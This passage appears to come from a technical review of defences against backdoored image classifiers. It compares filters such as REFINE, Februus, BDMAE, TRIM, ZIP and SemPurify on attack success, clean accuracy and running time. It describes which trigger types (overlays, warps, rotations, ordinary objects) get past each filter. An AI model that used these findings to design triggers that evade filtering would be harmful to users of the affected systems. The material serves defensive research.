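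Another result suggests that REFINE's filter does some of the classification. With a vision transformer, a different design of image classifier, filtering raised accuracy on clean images by 4 to 13 points, with the largest rise from 67.39% to 80.36%. A filter that only cleaned up images would be unlikely to help that much on images that were already clean. The filter seems to learn to recognise the object and then produce an image that the classifier labels correctly.

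### How much clean data, and from where?

None of these methods needs the trigger for training, but all need clean images. VIF and AIF can work with few. Do and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 training set from 7,000 images to 350 and tested the filters on the attack that generates a new pattern for each image.

With as many training steps as before, VIF's attack success rose only from 3.07% to 4.67%, and its loss of clean accuracy grew from 7.67 to 11.27 points. AIF's attack success rose from 5.30% to 12.96%. With fewer training steps as well, both filters still stopped most triggers but lost more than 26 points of clean accuracy, because they could not yet reproduce an image properly.

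REFINE needs far more data because its filter has to learn to produce entirely new images. In a test with the patch trigger, Chen, Shao and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 91.20% with all the available CIFAR-10 images and 83.93% with a fifth of them. In a separate test with 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, clean accuracy was 78.02%. Attack success stayed below 3% in all three cases.

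The images should also resemble the model's training data. Yu and colleagues, who developed a competing filter, criticise REFINE for relying heavily on such data, which a defender without access to the model will rarely have. Chen, Shao and colleagues tested how REFINE performs with different data by training the filter on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but a different mix of pictures. Clean accuracy fell from 91.18% without a filter to 88.39%, and attack success was 1.40%. REFINE can therefore tolerate some difference from the model's training data, at least when the classes are the same.

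Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, studied the same question for methods that repair the model. Clean images from the model's own training set preserved accuracy best. Images with altered brightness, computer-generated images and images from an outside collection all lowered it, especially when the repair changed many of the model's weights. But in some cases these other images removed the trojan more effectively, probably because they pushed the model further from its trojaned state. Wei and colleagues did not test input filters, but VIF, AIF and REFINE all learn from the model's response to the defender's images, so using images that differ from the training data could affect them too.

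### Access to the model

Unlike the 2017 auto-encoder, VIF, AIF and REFINE need the classifier during training to calculate how a small change to the filtered image would affect its output. This normally requires the classifier's weights, even though training the filter doesn't change them.

A defender who has the weights may also be able to repair the model, which sometimes works better than filtering. Do and colleagues compared their filters with neural attention distillation, which retrains the classifier on clean images using a fine-tuned copy of itself as a guide. On traffic signs, distillation cut attack success to 0.05% or less for all five attacks and slightly raised clean accuracy. But patches still succeeded 35.71% of the time on CIFAR-10, and picture overlays 88.34% of the time on handwritten digits, while VIF and AIF kept both rates below 3%.

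When the model runs on a vendor's server, Chen, Shao and colleagues suggest making a copy. The defender sends clean images to the vendor's model, records the score it gives every class, and trains a new model to produce the same scores. The defender can then train REFINE's filter on the copy and use the filter with the original. This kept the success rate below 4% for all seven attacks. It doesn't work if the vendor returns only a label, because the copy has to learn from the full set of scores.

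The copy may be more useful than the filter. In six of the seven attacks, the copy had almost no trojan, because the defender had trained it only on clean images. Without any filter, the attack success rate on the copy was between 1.1% and 4.3%, and its clean accuracy was 2.4 to 3.6 points higher than that of the vendor's model with REFINE. In those cases, the defender could have used the copy and stopped sending images to the vendor.

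The warp trojan was the exception. The copy had learned it from the vendor's scores on clean images alone, and warped images activated it 99.84% of the time.

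## Can image generators paint over triggers they have never seen?

VIF, AIF and REFINE all need clean images that suit the model. A defender who has none can use an image generator already trained on a large public collection of photographs. The generator has learned what photographs look like in general, so it can replace part of a picture with something plausible. Its training data did not include the attacker's trigger, so the generator is unlikely to paint the trigger back in.

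Some filters search for a suspicious region and repaint only that region. This leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but it fails if the search misses the trigger. Other filters skip the search, damage the whole image on purpose, and have the generator rebuild it.

### A heatmap of the model's decision

A trigger has to affect the model's label more than everything else in the picture, which could reveal where it is. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore proposes a filter that finds the part of the image that contributed most to the label, cuts it out and paints over the hole.

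To find that part, Februus uses GradCAM, a standard tool for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces a stack of small maps, each showing where a certain feature appears in the image. GradCAM gives every map a weight, which measures how much strengthening that feature would raise the score of the predicted label. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to 0:

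h = max(0, Σ αᵢ · aᵢ)

aᵢ is the value of map i at one point in the image, αᵢ is that map's weight, and h is the heatmap's value at that point. Suppose a trojaned classifier labels a stop sign with a flower sticker as a speed-limit sign. Its map for petals has a weight of 2, and its map for red octagons has a weight of −1. At the sticker, the maps' values are 0.9 and 0.2, so h is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. Elsewhere on the sign, the values are 0.1 and 0.8, so the sum is −0.6 and h is 0.

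Februus rescales the heatmap to between 0 and 1 and puts a grey box over everything above a threshold. Leaving the box in place would lower accuracy by as much as 10%, so a generator fills it in. Doan and colleagues trained their own generator on unlabelled clean images with grey boxes of random sizes in random places. They also trained two other networks to tell repainted pictures from real ones, one using the whole picture and the other using only the repainted part, and trained the generator to produce pictures that both would classify as real.

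The main tests of Februus used a flower, a Post-it note, a flag badge on a shirt and a facial tattoo as triggers. Februus cut attack success from 100% to 0.25% or less on all four datasets, and accuracy recovered to within a percentage point of the unfiltered model's. After filtering, the model did slightly better on triggered traffic signs than on clean ones, probably because the heatmap highlights the sticker on a triggered sign but the sign itself on a clean one, so Februus cuts out part of the clean sign.

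A trojan that depends on more than the trigger is harder to disarm by painting over the trigger. Doan and colleagues trained a face-recognition model whose trigger was meant to work on only 50 of its 170 people. Februus reduced attack success on those 50 from 97.95% to 15.24%. Cutting out more of each image would have reduced it further but also lowered the model's accuracy.

Februus relies on the trigger being a compact object that dominates the decision. When Do and colleagues tested it on their five kinds of trigger, 93% to 100% of picture overlays and 70% to 99% of warps still worked, depending on the dataset. An overlay covers the whole image, so cutting out the region that most influences the decision leaves most of the overlay in place. Februus did better against patches in colour photographs, with 12.63% still working on CIFAR-10.

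The filter also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 27 to 56 points in this test. Do and colleagues explain that it removed trigger-free regions that were important for recognising the object. Doan and colleagues chose their threshold to keep this loss below 2% on clean test images, so the two groups probably ran the filter with different settings.

GradCAM needs to see inside the model, so Februus is no use to a customer whose vendor returns only labels.

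### Hiding three-quarters of the picture

*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) presents BDMAE, a filter that needs no clean images and no access to the model beyond the labels it returns. BDMAE uses a masked auto-encoder, a public network trained to fill in missing parts of images. The network divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares and can restore the content even when 75% of them are missing.

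BDMAE hides a random 75% of the squares, lets the network fill them in, and repeats this with many different masks. It then gives each square two scores.

- The image score measures how much the square differs from its restored versions. A trigger has little to do with its surroundings, so the network is unlikely to reproduce it.
- The label score is the share of all masks that both hid the square and changed the model's label.

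The image score works better for large, complex triggers, and the label score works better for small ones. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) adapted BDMAE to models that take both pictures and text, and kept only the image score. Such models usually answer in free text, so there is no class label to compare.

Suppose BDMAE tries 100 masks, and the label changes exactly when a mask hides the one square that contains the trigger. If 75 masks hide that square, the square's label score is 0.75. About three-quarters of those 75 masks also hide any given harmless square, which therefore scores about 0.56.

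This gap is too small for one threshold to work for every image. Since triggers are usually in one piece, BDMAE makes new masks that start at the highest-scoring squares and spread to their neighbours. These masks cover the trigger more exactly, which widens the gap. BDMAE then restores the suspicious squares at several thresholds and merges the results, leaving the other squares unchanged.

Sun and colleagues designed BDMAE for triggers that cover a small area. When Yu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success of a small patch from 100% to 0.66%, with a recovered accuracy of 86.17%. But a Hello Kitty overlay at a strength of 0.1 still worked 97.00% of the time. The cartoon is in every square, so the network fills in the hidden squares from visible ones that also contain it. In a test by Chen, Shao and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10, 84.80% of such overlays and 99.92% of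 warps still worked.

A purified image can look excellent and still contain the trigger. Yu and colleagues measured how similar each filter's output was to the original image, on a scale where 1 means identical. BDMAE scored 0.99 on warped images, higher than any other filter, because it changed almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, 57.27% of the warped images still activated the trojan after filtering.

### Repainting one object at a time

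TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy published in September 2026, also works from labels alone, but it divides the picture into objects instead of squares.

1. Segment Anything, a public model that outlines objects without naming them, splits the image into regions.
2. TRIM sets aside any region that covers more than 25% of the image, because it is probably the main object or the background.
3. It repaints each remaining region in a separate copy of the image and sends every copy to the model. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, does the repainting in large photographs. In small ones, TRIM fills the region from the surrounding pixels.
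4. It flags every region whose removal changed the label, then repaints all the flagged regions in the original image.

In one example, a classifier labeled a photograph of a cassette player with a yellow square in the corner as "tench", a kind of fish. TRIM repainted the player's door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and the base of a monitor, which did not change the label. When it repainted the yellow square, the label changed to "cassette player".

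Repainting can also change a label by removing image content the model uses for classification, which limits how much TRIM can safely repaint. In a test with a 24 × 24 pixel patch, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the share of candidate regions selected for repainting from 15% to 50%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 38.2%, and attack success rose from 3.6% to 12.1%.

Across five attacks, TRIM cut average attack success from 97.94% to 3.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.45% to 5.06% on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Even without a filter, one of the five attacks succeeded only 10.46% of the time on the larger ImageNet photographs, which is about chance for ten classes. Excluding that attack, the ImageNet averages are 95.45% before filtering and 4.85% after.

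It is less clear how TRIM handles overlays. TRIM reduced the success rate of one of the five attacks, "Blended", to about 6% on both datasets. Most papers use that name for a faint picture over the whole image, but this paper describes the triggers in the comparison as 3 × 3 pixels and never states whether Blended covers the whole image. If it was a small faint patch, the result is not evidence about overlays. If it covered the image, the 25% limit would have kept TRIM from repainting it in one piece. Blended was also the hardest of three triggers for TRIM on each of four other datasets, where it still worked 3.43% to 10.08% of the time.

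TRIM's search suits triggers that look like ordinary objects, which many other filters miss. TRIM cut the success rate of one attack, which used a visible, meaningful trigger adapted to each scene, from 91.61% to 5.13% on the ImageNet photographs. TRIM is least effective against triggers that change with every image, where 16.34% of attacks still succeed. These triggers are hard to isolate as a region and seldom match the past triggers that TRIM stores.

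TRIM can also miss triggers when a picture contains two of them. If either is enough to activate the trojan, repainting one leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a limitation of this kind, although a pair of triggers succeeded only 3.45% of the time in their test.

### Drowning the trigger in noise

A filter that rebuilds the whole image doesn't have to find the trigger. Most filters of this type use a diffusion model, an image generator trained on photographs with added random noise, ranging from a trace to enough to hide the picture completely. The model learns to predict the noise in each photograph. It can then generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To purify an existing picture, the filter adds noise to it and uses the model to remove it.

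The noisy image is:

x' = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x is the input, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a sets the mixture, from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, a is 0.5, and a faint trigger brightens the pixels it covers by 0.1. Both square roots are about 0.71. The trigger now adds only 0.07 to each pixel it covers, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, ten times as much, so the trigger can't be detected from any single pixel.

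However, the diffusion model processes many pixels together. Averaging over 100 neighbouring pixels reduces the noise to 0.07, the same size as the trigger's effect. A broad area of altered colour can therefore survive noise that would hide a fine pattern. The stop sign survives for the same reason. More noise would hide the broad area too, but the model would have to generate more of the picture itself.

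Sun and colleagues compared BDMAE with DiffPure, an earlier diffusion filter, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Attack success was about 16% after DiffPure and below 1% after BDMAE. The researchers warn that a generator trained on different images, such as ones with a different resolution, may produce images that look right overall but differ in the details the classifier needs.

### Blurring before rebuilding

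According to *BDFirewall* (2025), ZIP (2023) first damages the image by turning it grey and blurring it with an average of neighbouring pixels. It then uses a diffusion model to restore what these steps removed.

A blur has the same limits as the averaging filter in the two-pixel example. It removes the trigger (1, −1), but the trigger (1, 1) raises the average, so a restoration consistent with the blurred image has to preserve it.

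ZIP assumes that triggers consist of fine detail or colour. *BDFirewall* attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way, and proposes removing the most visible triggers first and the faintest last. Yu and colleagues object that this method needs some clean images to set its thresholds, which a vendor's customer may not have.

*DataElixir* (2023) and *SampDetox* also vary the treatment. *DataElixir* uses a label check to decide which images to repaint, so it relies on that check to detect the trigger.

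SampDetox, from 2024, purifies every image in two stages. It first adds light noise everywhere and removes it, which should destroy faint triggers. It then measures structural similarity to locate any conspicuous trigger, adds heavy noise there, and lets the diffusion model rebuild that part. SampDetox assumes that a trigger is either faint enough for the light noise to destroy or confined to a region that the filter can locate.

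### Telling the generator what is in the picture

A generator working from a blurred image has to fill in the missing details. SemPurify (Yu et al., October 2026) helps it by supplying a description of the original. A separate public network, the Recognize Anything Model, first turns the unblurred image into a list of tags, such as "clock", "church" and "stormy", and an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that captures finer visual detail. SemPurify then blurs the image, and a text-to-image diffusion model rebuilds it from the blurred version, the tags and the embedding.

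The tagging network has no trojan, so the trigger should have no special effect on it. In one example, a patch made a trojaned classifier label a picture of a church as "dog". The patch added two tags to the tagging network's list, "daylight" and "lead to", but none related to dogs.

Yu and colleagues tested the tags and the embedding, separately and together, on a trigger that overlays a cartoon elephant. With only the tags, attack success was 0.31%, but recovered accuracy was 60.22%. With only the embedding, attack success was 6.96% and recovered accuracy was 72.58%. With both, attack success was 6.11% and recovered accuracy was 77.65%. The embedding preserves more of the original picture, apparently including some of the trigger.

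SemPurify depends on the description leaving out the trigger. None of the five triggers in its main test was an ordinary object that belonged in the scene. If the trigger were a pair of reading glasses, an accurate tagger would list "glasses", and the generator would likely paint them back.

### Five filters on the same attacks

Yu and colleagues compared these filters on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They used five triggers: a small patch, a patch trained to survive changes such as resizing, an overlay of random noise, a cartoon overlay and a warp. The table lists attack success and then recovered accuracy, each averaged over the five triggers.

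| Filter | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.89% / 10.08% | 99.77% / 5.90% | 89.92% / 18.82% |
| BDMAE | 40.32% / 45.92% | 26.23% / 65.74% | 35.66% / 44.79% |
| ZIP | 2.73% / 71.71% | 6.77% / 75.29% | 6.61% / 78.79% |
| DataElixir | 1.32% / 68.94% | 13.62% / 34.34% | 34.37% / 55.73% |
| SampDetox | 0.90% / 74.45% | 5.27% / 46.98% | 29.44% / 59.05% |
| SemPurify | 1.19% / 85.00% | 2.35% / 85.76% | 3.18% / 82.57% |

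SemPurify had the highest recovered accuracy on every dataset, though its own developers ran the comparison. On CIFAR-10, SampDetox stopped slightly more attacks than SemPurify but gave the right label about ten percentage points less often. SampDetox's low attack success rate on traffic signs is less impressive because the model correctly classified only 51.94% of clean signs after SampDetox rebuilt them.

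The averages hide complete failures. The next table shows attack success on Imagenette for each trigger, rounded to whole percentages.

| Trigger | No filter | BDMAE | ZIP | DataElixir | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Patch trained to survive changes | 69% | 21% | 8% | 46% | 31% | 7% |
| Random-noise overlay | 100% | 57% | 5% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
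| Cartoon overlay | 84% | 1% | 16% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Warp | 99% | 98% | 2% | 27% | 16% | 1% |

Every filter stopped the small patch, but the noise overlay passed through DataElixir and SampDetox almost unaffected. DataElixir's check probably missed the overlay. The model's accuracy on clean images was 86.19% without the filter and 86.22% with it, which suggests DataElixir flagged hardly any images.

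SampDetox treats every image, so it must have failed differently. The overlay, at a strength of 0.2, may be too strong for the light noise of the first stage, and it has no specific location for the second stage to find. Yu and colleagues could still see the noise after purification. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of overlay succeeded less than 1% of the time with either filter, so image size seems to matter too.

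The filters can also protect models that do more than assign labels. Yu and colleagues tested them on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using a nearly invisible pattern as the trigger. On two datasets, SemPurify reduced attack success from over 98% to 0.20% and 3.20%. Attack success was at most 6.26% with ZIP, DataElixir and SampDetox, but 35.59% and 49.33% with BDMAE.

The tests of SemPurify also included a model that enlarges photographs, which a trigger caused to output a picture of a black bug. SemPurify lowered the output's similarity to the bug from 0.86 to 0.20, but it also made enlargements of clean photographs less accurate, lowering their similarity to the correct picture from 0.89 to 0.78.

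### Why do tests of ZIP disagree?

ZIP did well against overlays in Yu and colleagues' test, but two other groups found that it hardly worked on them in large photographs.

| Tested by the developers of | Photographs | Overlay | Poisoned training images | Success before ZIP | Success after ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemPurify | 10 classes, 256 × 256 | Random noise, strength 0.2 | 5% | 99.77% | 4.58% |
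| SemPurify | 10 classes, 256 × 256 | Cartoon elephant, strength 0.1 | 5% | 84.44% | 15.77% |
| TRIM | 10 classes, 256 × 256 | "Blended", not described | 10% | 99.97% | 88.12% |
| REFINE | 50 classes, 224 × 224 | Hello Kitty, strength 0.1 | 10% | 98.93% | 92.98% |

The 4.58% is for random noise, which is part of the answer. A blur that averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter of its strength, but areas of solid colour larger than the block keep their full strength. A cartoon consists largely of such areas, so the elephant, at 15.77%, is the fairer comparison with REFINE's test.

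That still leaves a gap of 77 points. The elephant attack was weaker to begin with, and BDMAE, DataElixir and SampDetox all reduced its success rate to less than 2%. But 96.08% of Hello Kitty overlays got past BDMAE in Chen, Shao and colleagues' photographs. Yu and colleagues poisoned half as large a share of the training data, so their model may have learned to respond only to a nearly perfect copy of the overlay. The cartoon, the number of classes and the classifier also differed, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

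TRIM's test probably used much the same photographs as SemPurify's, but its result is close to REFINE's. The two groups also tested ZIP against four of the same types of attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and their results differ by less than five points in seven of the eight cases. On CIFAR-10, both found that ZIP reduced overlays to less than 4%. A blur of a given width removes much more of a picture that is only 32 pixels across, which may be why ZIP stops overlays on CIFAR-10 but not in larger photographs.

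The eighth case is the patch on CIFAR-10, where results vary even more between studies. After ZIP, attack success was 0.90% with Yu and colleagues' 2 × 2 patch. With 3 × 3 patches, it was 5.56% in TRIM's test and 19.06% in REFINE's. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 39.12% with a 7 × 7 patch.

Patch size can explain this trend. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it, and the trigger is a white square on black. A 2 × 2 square fills at most four of the nine pixels in any block, so its brightest point drops to 44% of its original brightness. A 3 × 3 square keeps one pixel at full brightness, and a 7 × 7 square keeps 25.

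*Lite-BD* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the patch still worked 100% of the time after ZIP and 98.8% after SampDetox, compared with about 1% for both in Yu and colleagues' test. *Lite-BD* presents a rival filter, which reduced the same attack's success rate to 2.4%. Because the results differ so much, a defender can't rely on a published figure for a patch unless the patch and the filter's settings match those tested.

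The same patch can give different results in different attacks. Chen, Shao and colleagues used identical patches in an ordinary patch attack and a label-consistent attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. After ZIP, the ordinary attack succeeded 19.06% of the time on CIFAR-10 and the label-consistent attack 90.08%. The label-consistent attack also distorts the poisoned images to make their real content harder to learn from. This pushes the model to rely on the patch, so it may recognise a blurred copy more readily. Whether a generator disables a trigger therefore depends partly on how the attacker trained the model, which the defender can't tell from the image.

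### A trigger with nothing to paint over

Rotation defeats both strategies. Chen, Shao and colleagues tested three filters against an attack whose trigger is the angle of the picture.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| ShrinkPad | 100% | 100% |
| BDMAE | 100% | 100% |
| ZIP | 98.89% | 98.57% |

(ShrinkPad uses no generator and only shrinks the image and pads the border.)

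When the trigger is a rotation of the whole image, BDMAE has no foreign region to find. If it masks some squares, its auto-encoder fills them in to match the visible ones, at the same angle. ZIP's blurring does not straighten the image, and its diffusion model restores the detail by following the tilted outlines that remain.

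## What does filtering cost when almost every input is clean?

When a purifier runs on every input, most of those inputs have no trigger to remove. If only one input in thousands has a trigger, a small loss on clean inputs can outweigh a large gain on triggered ones.

In traffic-sign tests by Yu and colleagues, five trojaned classifiers read 98.10% of clean signs correctly on average without a filter. The table shows their accuracy with each filter and how many more signs they would misread out of 10,000 clean ones.

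| Filter | Clean accuracy | Extra misreadings per 10,000 clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | 97.34% | 76 |
| DataElixir | 94.83% | 327 |
| SemPurify | 90.81% | 729 |
| ZIP | 81.30% | 1,680 |
| SampDetox | 51.94% | 4,616 |
| ShrinkPad | 51.44% | 4,666 |

Suppose one sign in 10,000 has a trigger. SemPurify raises the chance of reading that sign correctly from 5.90% to 85.76%, but it also makes the classifier misread 729 more of the 9,999 clean signs. If every misreading did equal harm, SemPurify would be worth using only when more than about one sign in 12 had a trigger. At one in 10,000, it would be worth using only if a misreading caused by the attacker did more than about 900 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is possible, since the attacker can choose where to put the trigger, such as on the stop sign at the busiest junction.

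The loss also depends on the model. With SemPurify, clean accuracy was 93.44% for the classifier whose trigger was a small patch and 81.64% for the one whose trigger was a warp. A defender can at least measure this loss in advance, because this takes only labeled clean images.

### Turning up the strength

If the defender doesn't know the trigger, the filter has to weaken many features to be reasonably likely to weaken the right one. The classifier needs some of those features to recognise clean images.

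Chen, Shao and colleagues, who developed REFINE, varied the strength of two other filters on CIFAR-10, with a patch as the trigger. They gave ShrinkPad a wider border, which leaves less room for the picture, and made BDMAE hide more of each image before restoring it. With both filters, attack success and clean accuracy fell together as the strength increased. They found that this happened because stronger filtering moved the classifier's internal features for triggered images away from where the trojan had put them, and also moved the features for clean images away from their usual place.

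Object detectors can lose even more accuracy, because they need sharp edges to place a box around each object. In one test of *ODPure*, damaging the images cut the model's detection score from 78.3% to 42.8%, and 34.5% of attacks still worked. Rebuilding the images with a diffusion model raised the score only to 51.5% and lowered attack success to 30.0%.

*ODPure* recovers most of the remaining loss by making 45 copies of each image, each damaged in a different way or to a different degree. It rebuilds them all and keeps an object only if at least ten similar detections of it appear across the copies. In another test, the model scored 52.8% on clean images without a filter, 52.0% with *ODPure* and 30.6% with ZIP. *ODPure* needs extra computation because the diffusion model has to rebuild all 45 copies of every image.

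Stronger filtering does not always stop more attacks. TRIM ignores any region above a certain size, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied that limit on ImageNet photographs.

| Largest region TRIM may repaint | Clean images with visible damage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the image | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 4.5% | 10.6% |

Raising the limit beyond 30% did more damage to clean images and also increased attack success, probably because TRIM starts repainting the main object, which leaves the classifier with less evidence for the true label. A defender without a trigger to test on could see the damage to clean images but not the rise in attack success.

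### What does REFINE's theorem prove?

Chen, Shao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the trade-off. A model F first computes internal features f(x) for an image x, with one score for each of K classes. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a standard function called softmax. If x̃ is the filtered version of x, their Theorem 1 reads:

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

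The left side is the average distance between the model's probabilities before and after filtering. On the right, μ is the distribution of features over all original images, and μ̃ is the distribution of features over all filtered images. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The factor α is the largest ratio of the probability of a filtered image given its original to the overall probability of that filtered image.

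In words, predictions can't move far unless the internal features do. The idea is sound, but the theorem is false as printed. Suppose the only images are a cat and a dog, equally common, and the filter swaps them. The distribution of images stays the same, so W₁ is 0. Since α is 2, the right side is also 0, and the theorem implies that no prediction changes, when in fact every prediction does.

The mistake is in how the proof handles the classes whose probabilities change most. It picks them separately for each pair of images, then treats the choice as if it were the same for every pair. Comparing each image with its own filtered version avoids the problem:

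‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖

This holds for every image because softmax never increases the distance between two sets of scores. It also gives the right answer for the swapped images, whose features change a lot.

Mild filters fail because they don't move the scores far enough to restore the true label. Suppose a trigger gives the attacker's label a score of 4 and the true label a score of 0. The smallest change that makes the scores equal moves both to 2, a distance of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. A filter that moves the scores a distance of only 1 can't make them equal, whichever direction it moves them in.

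The inequality does not imply a trade-off, because it does not determine how far the filter moves clean images. In the two-pixel example, averaging satisfies the inequality. It removes the trigger by moving the triggered image (3, 1) to (2, 2), and it leaves the clean image (2, 2) unchanged.

Deriving a trade-off requires assuming that the filter can't treat triggered and clean images differently. The experiment with ShrinkPad and BDMAE supports this assumption for two filters and one patch, but the assumption may be false for a filter that suits its data better. Chen, Shao and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee accuracy on clean images, so REFINE's training needs a separate term to preserve it.

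### When clean inputs contain the trigger

If the trigger is an ordinary thing, such as a pair of glasses, a filter cannot always remove it without also removing ordinary content from some clean inputs. If a share p of clean inputs contain the trigger, and the filter removes ordinary content from at most a share e of clean inputs, then at least a share p − e of clean inputs pass through with the trigger intact.

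For example, if 5% of staff photographs show a certain model of glasses and the filter may alter at most 1% of all staff photographs, at least four in five photographs with those glasses pass unaltered. A filter that can't distinguish the attacker's photograph from the staff's will usually let the attacker's glasses through too.

A trigger this common might reveal the trojan during testing, so a careful attacker would choose a rarer one. If only one photograph in 1,000 shows the glasses, p is smaller than e, and the counting argument no longer guarantees that any get through. The defender could remove the glasses from every photograph that shows them while altering only 0.1% of all photographs.

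However, the filter would need a way to select which photographs to alter. If it altered 1% of photographs at random, it would remove only about 1% of the glasses. Removing every feature as rare as the glasses could alter most photographs. If 1,000 different features each appeared independently in one photograph in 1,000, about 63% of photographs would contain at least one of them.

This argument is based on how many images the filter alters, but a model can still classify an altered image correctly. A filter that removed glasses from every face would barely reduce the accuracy of a face-recognition model that doesn't rely on them. Removing a trigger reduces accuracy more when the model also uses that feature to recognise clean images.

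### One triggered input in 10,000

Detectors have a similar problem with rare triggers. The decision trees that Liu and colleagues tested in 2017 caught 99.8% of triggers but falsely flagged 12.2% of clean inputs. If one input in 10,000 has a trigger, the detector will almost certainly flag it, but it will also flag about 1,220 of the 9,999 clean inputs. More than 99.9% of the flagged inputs are therefore clean.

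The share of alarms that are real is:

r = q · d / (q · d + (1 − q) · a)

Here q is the share of inputs with a trigger, d is the share of triggers the detector catches, and a is the false alarm rate. In this example r is about 0.0008. Raising d from 99.8% to 100% would make almost no difference. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one clean input in 10,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the defender would have to run about 30,000 clean inputs through the detector with no false alarms.

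Newer filters still raise far more false alarms than that. TRIM's false alarm rate was between 2.92% and 6.19% in tests with four kinds of attack. At those rates, it would flag about 290 to 620 clean inputs for each triggered one.

At an automated door, 1,220 false alarms in 10,000 entries would make the system very hard to use, and a guard who had seen hundreds of them might stop checking carefully.

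Purifying the flagged inputs does less harm than rejecting them. Suppose a detector flags 5% of clean traffic signs and SemPurify purifies only those. If accuracy on those signs falls by the average amount, the classifier misreads about 36 more signs per 10,000, compared with 729 when SemPurify purifies every sign. This estimate may be too low, because the clean signs that look suspicious to a detector may also be the hardest to restore. Any trigger the detector misses reaches the model unchanged.

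The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the defender can't predict the real figure from past inputs. An attacker may leave a trojan unused for months and then use it ten times in a day.

### How long does filtering take?

Filtering also delays every clean input. Yu and colleagues timed six filters on 50 photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, using one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The last column shows how long 10,000 photographs would take at the same speed.

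| Filter | Seconds per image | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.0047 | 47 seconds |
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 35 minutes |
| SemPurify | 0.51 | 85 minutes |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 2.9 hours |
| SampDetox | 12.21 | 34 hours |
| DataElixir | 15.29 | 42 hours |

A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in the time SemPurify takes to clean one image, and more than 200 metres in the time DataElixir takes. SemPurify is faster but uses more memory. It needed 5.8 gigabytes on the processor, while none of the others needed more than 1.8.

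TRIM's running time depends on how it repaints. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 5.87 seconds per repaint with Stable Diffusion on a fast consumer graphics card. A typical ImageNet photograph has about 52 candidate regions, so repainting them one by one would take about five minutes. But the paper reports a total repainting time of 7.2 to 7.4 seconds for such a photograph and does not explain the difference.

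TRIM can save time by storing regions it has already checked. After 1,000 photographs, it had to repaint only 28% of the candidate regions. Filling a region from the surrounding pixels takes 0.02 seconds, but the result may look less natural in a large photograph. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say that not every configuration of TRIM runs in real time.

Most of REFINE's computation happens during training. Training its filter for CIFAR-10 took about 37 minutes, and filtering and classifying 10,000 small images then took 6.31 seconds. A defender with access to the model and suitable training images can therefore avoid most of the delay by training the filter in advance.

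### Correcting the model's internal activity

FIRE, the method in *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, February 2026), is also fast. It corrects the model's internal activity while the model processes an image, and changes neither the input nor the model's weights.

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers. Ahlers and colleagues found that, in at least one layer, a trigger tends to shift these numbers in roughly the same direction whatever the image shows. If the defender can estimate the shift, FIRE can subtract it and pass the corrected numbers to the later layers.

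FIRE estimates the shift b from inputs that a separate detector has flagged:

b = ½ · (m_flagged − m_clean) + ½ · (m_flagged − m_damaged)

Each m is an average of the layer's activations. The first is taken over flagged inputs, the second over a small set of clean images, and the third over copies of the flagged inputs that FIRE has blurred and recoloured, on the assumption that this weakens the trigger more than the rest of the image.

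Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and their averages are (4, 1) for flagged inputs, (1, 1) for clean images and (2, 1) for damaged copies. Subtracting the clean and damaged averages from the flagged average gives (3, 0) and (2, 0), and b is the mean of these differences, (2.5, 0). FIRE would subtract b from a flagged stop sign at (5, 2), correcting it to (2.5, 2).

FIRE tries a correction at each of five points in the network, starting with the earliest, and returns the first label that differs from the model's original label. If no correction changes the label, FIRE returns the original one.

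Ahlers and colleagues first tested the idea with known triggers, using 100 pairs of clean and triggered images to estimate the shift. The best place to correct the shift varied with the attack. For warps on CIFAR-10, correcting it at the first layer recovered the true label for 13.33% of images, while correcting it at the output of a later block recovered the label for 89.69%. With the best place chosen for each test, recovered accuracy was within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 tests. The largest gap was 13.41 points, on traffic signs with a new pattern for each image.

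They then tested FIRE on a series of triggered images without giving it the trigger. The table shows the recovered accuracy for one of the networks.

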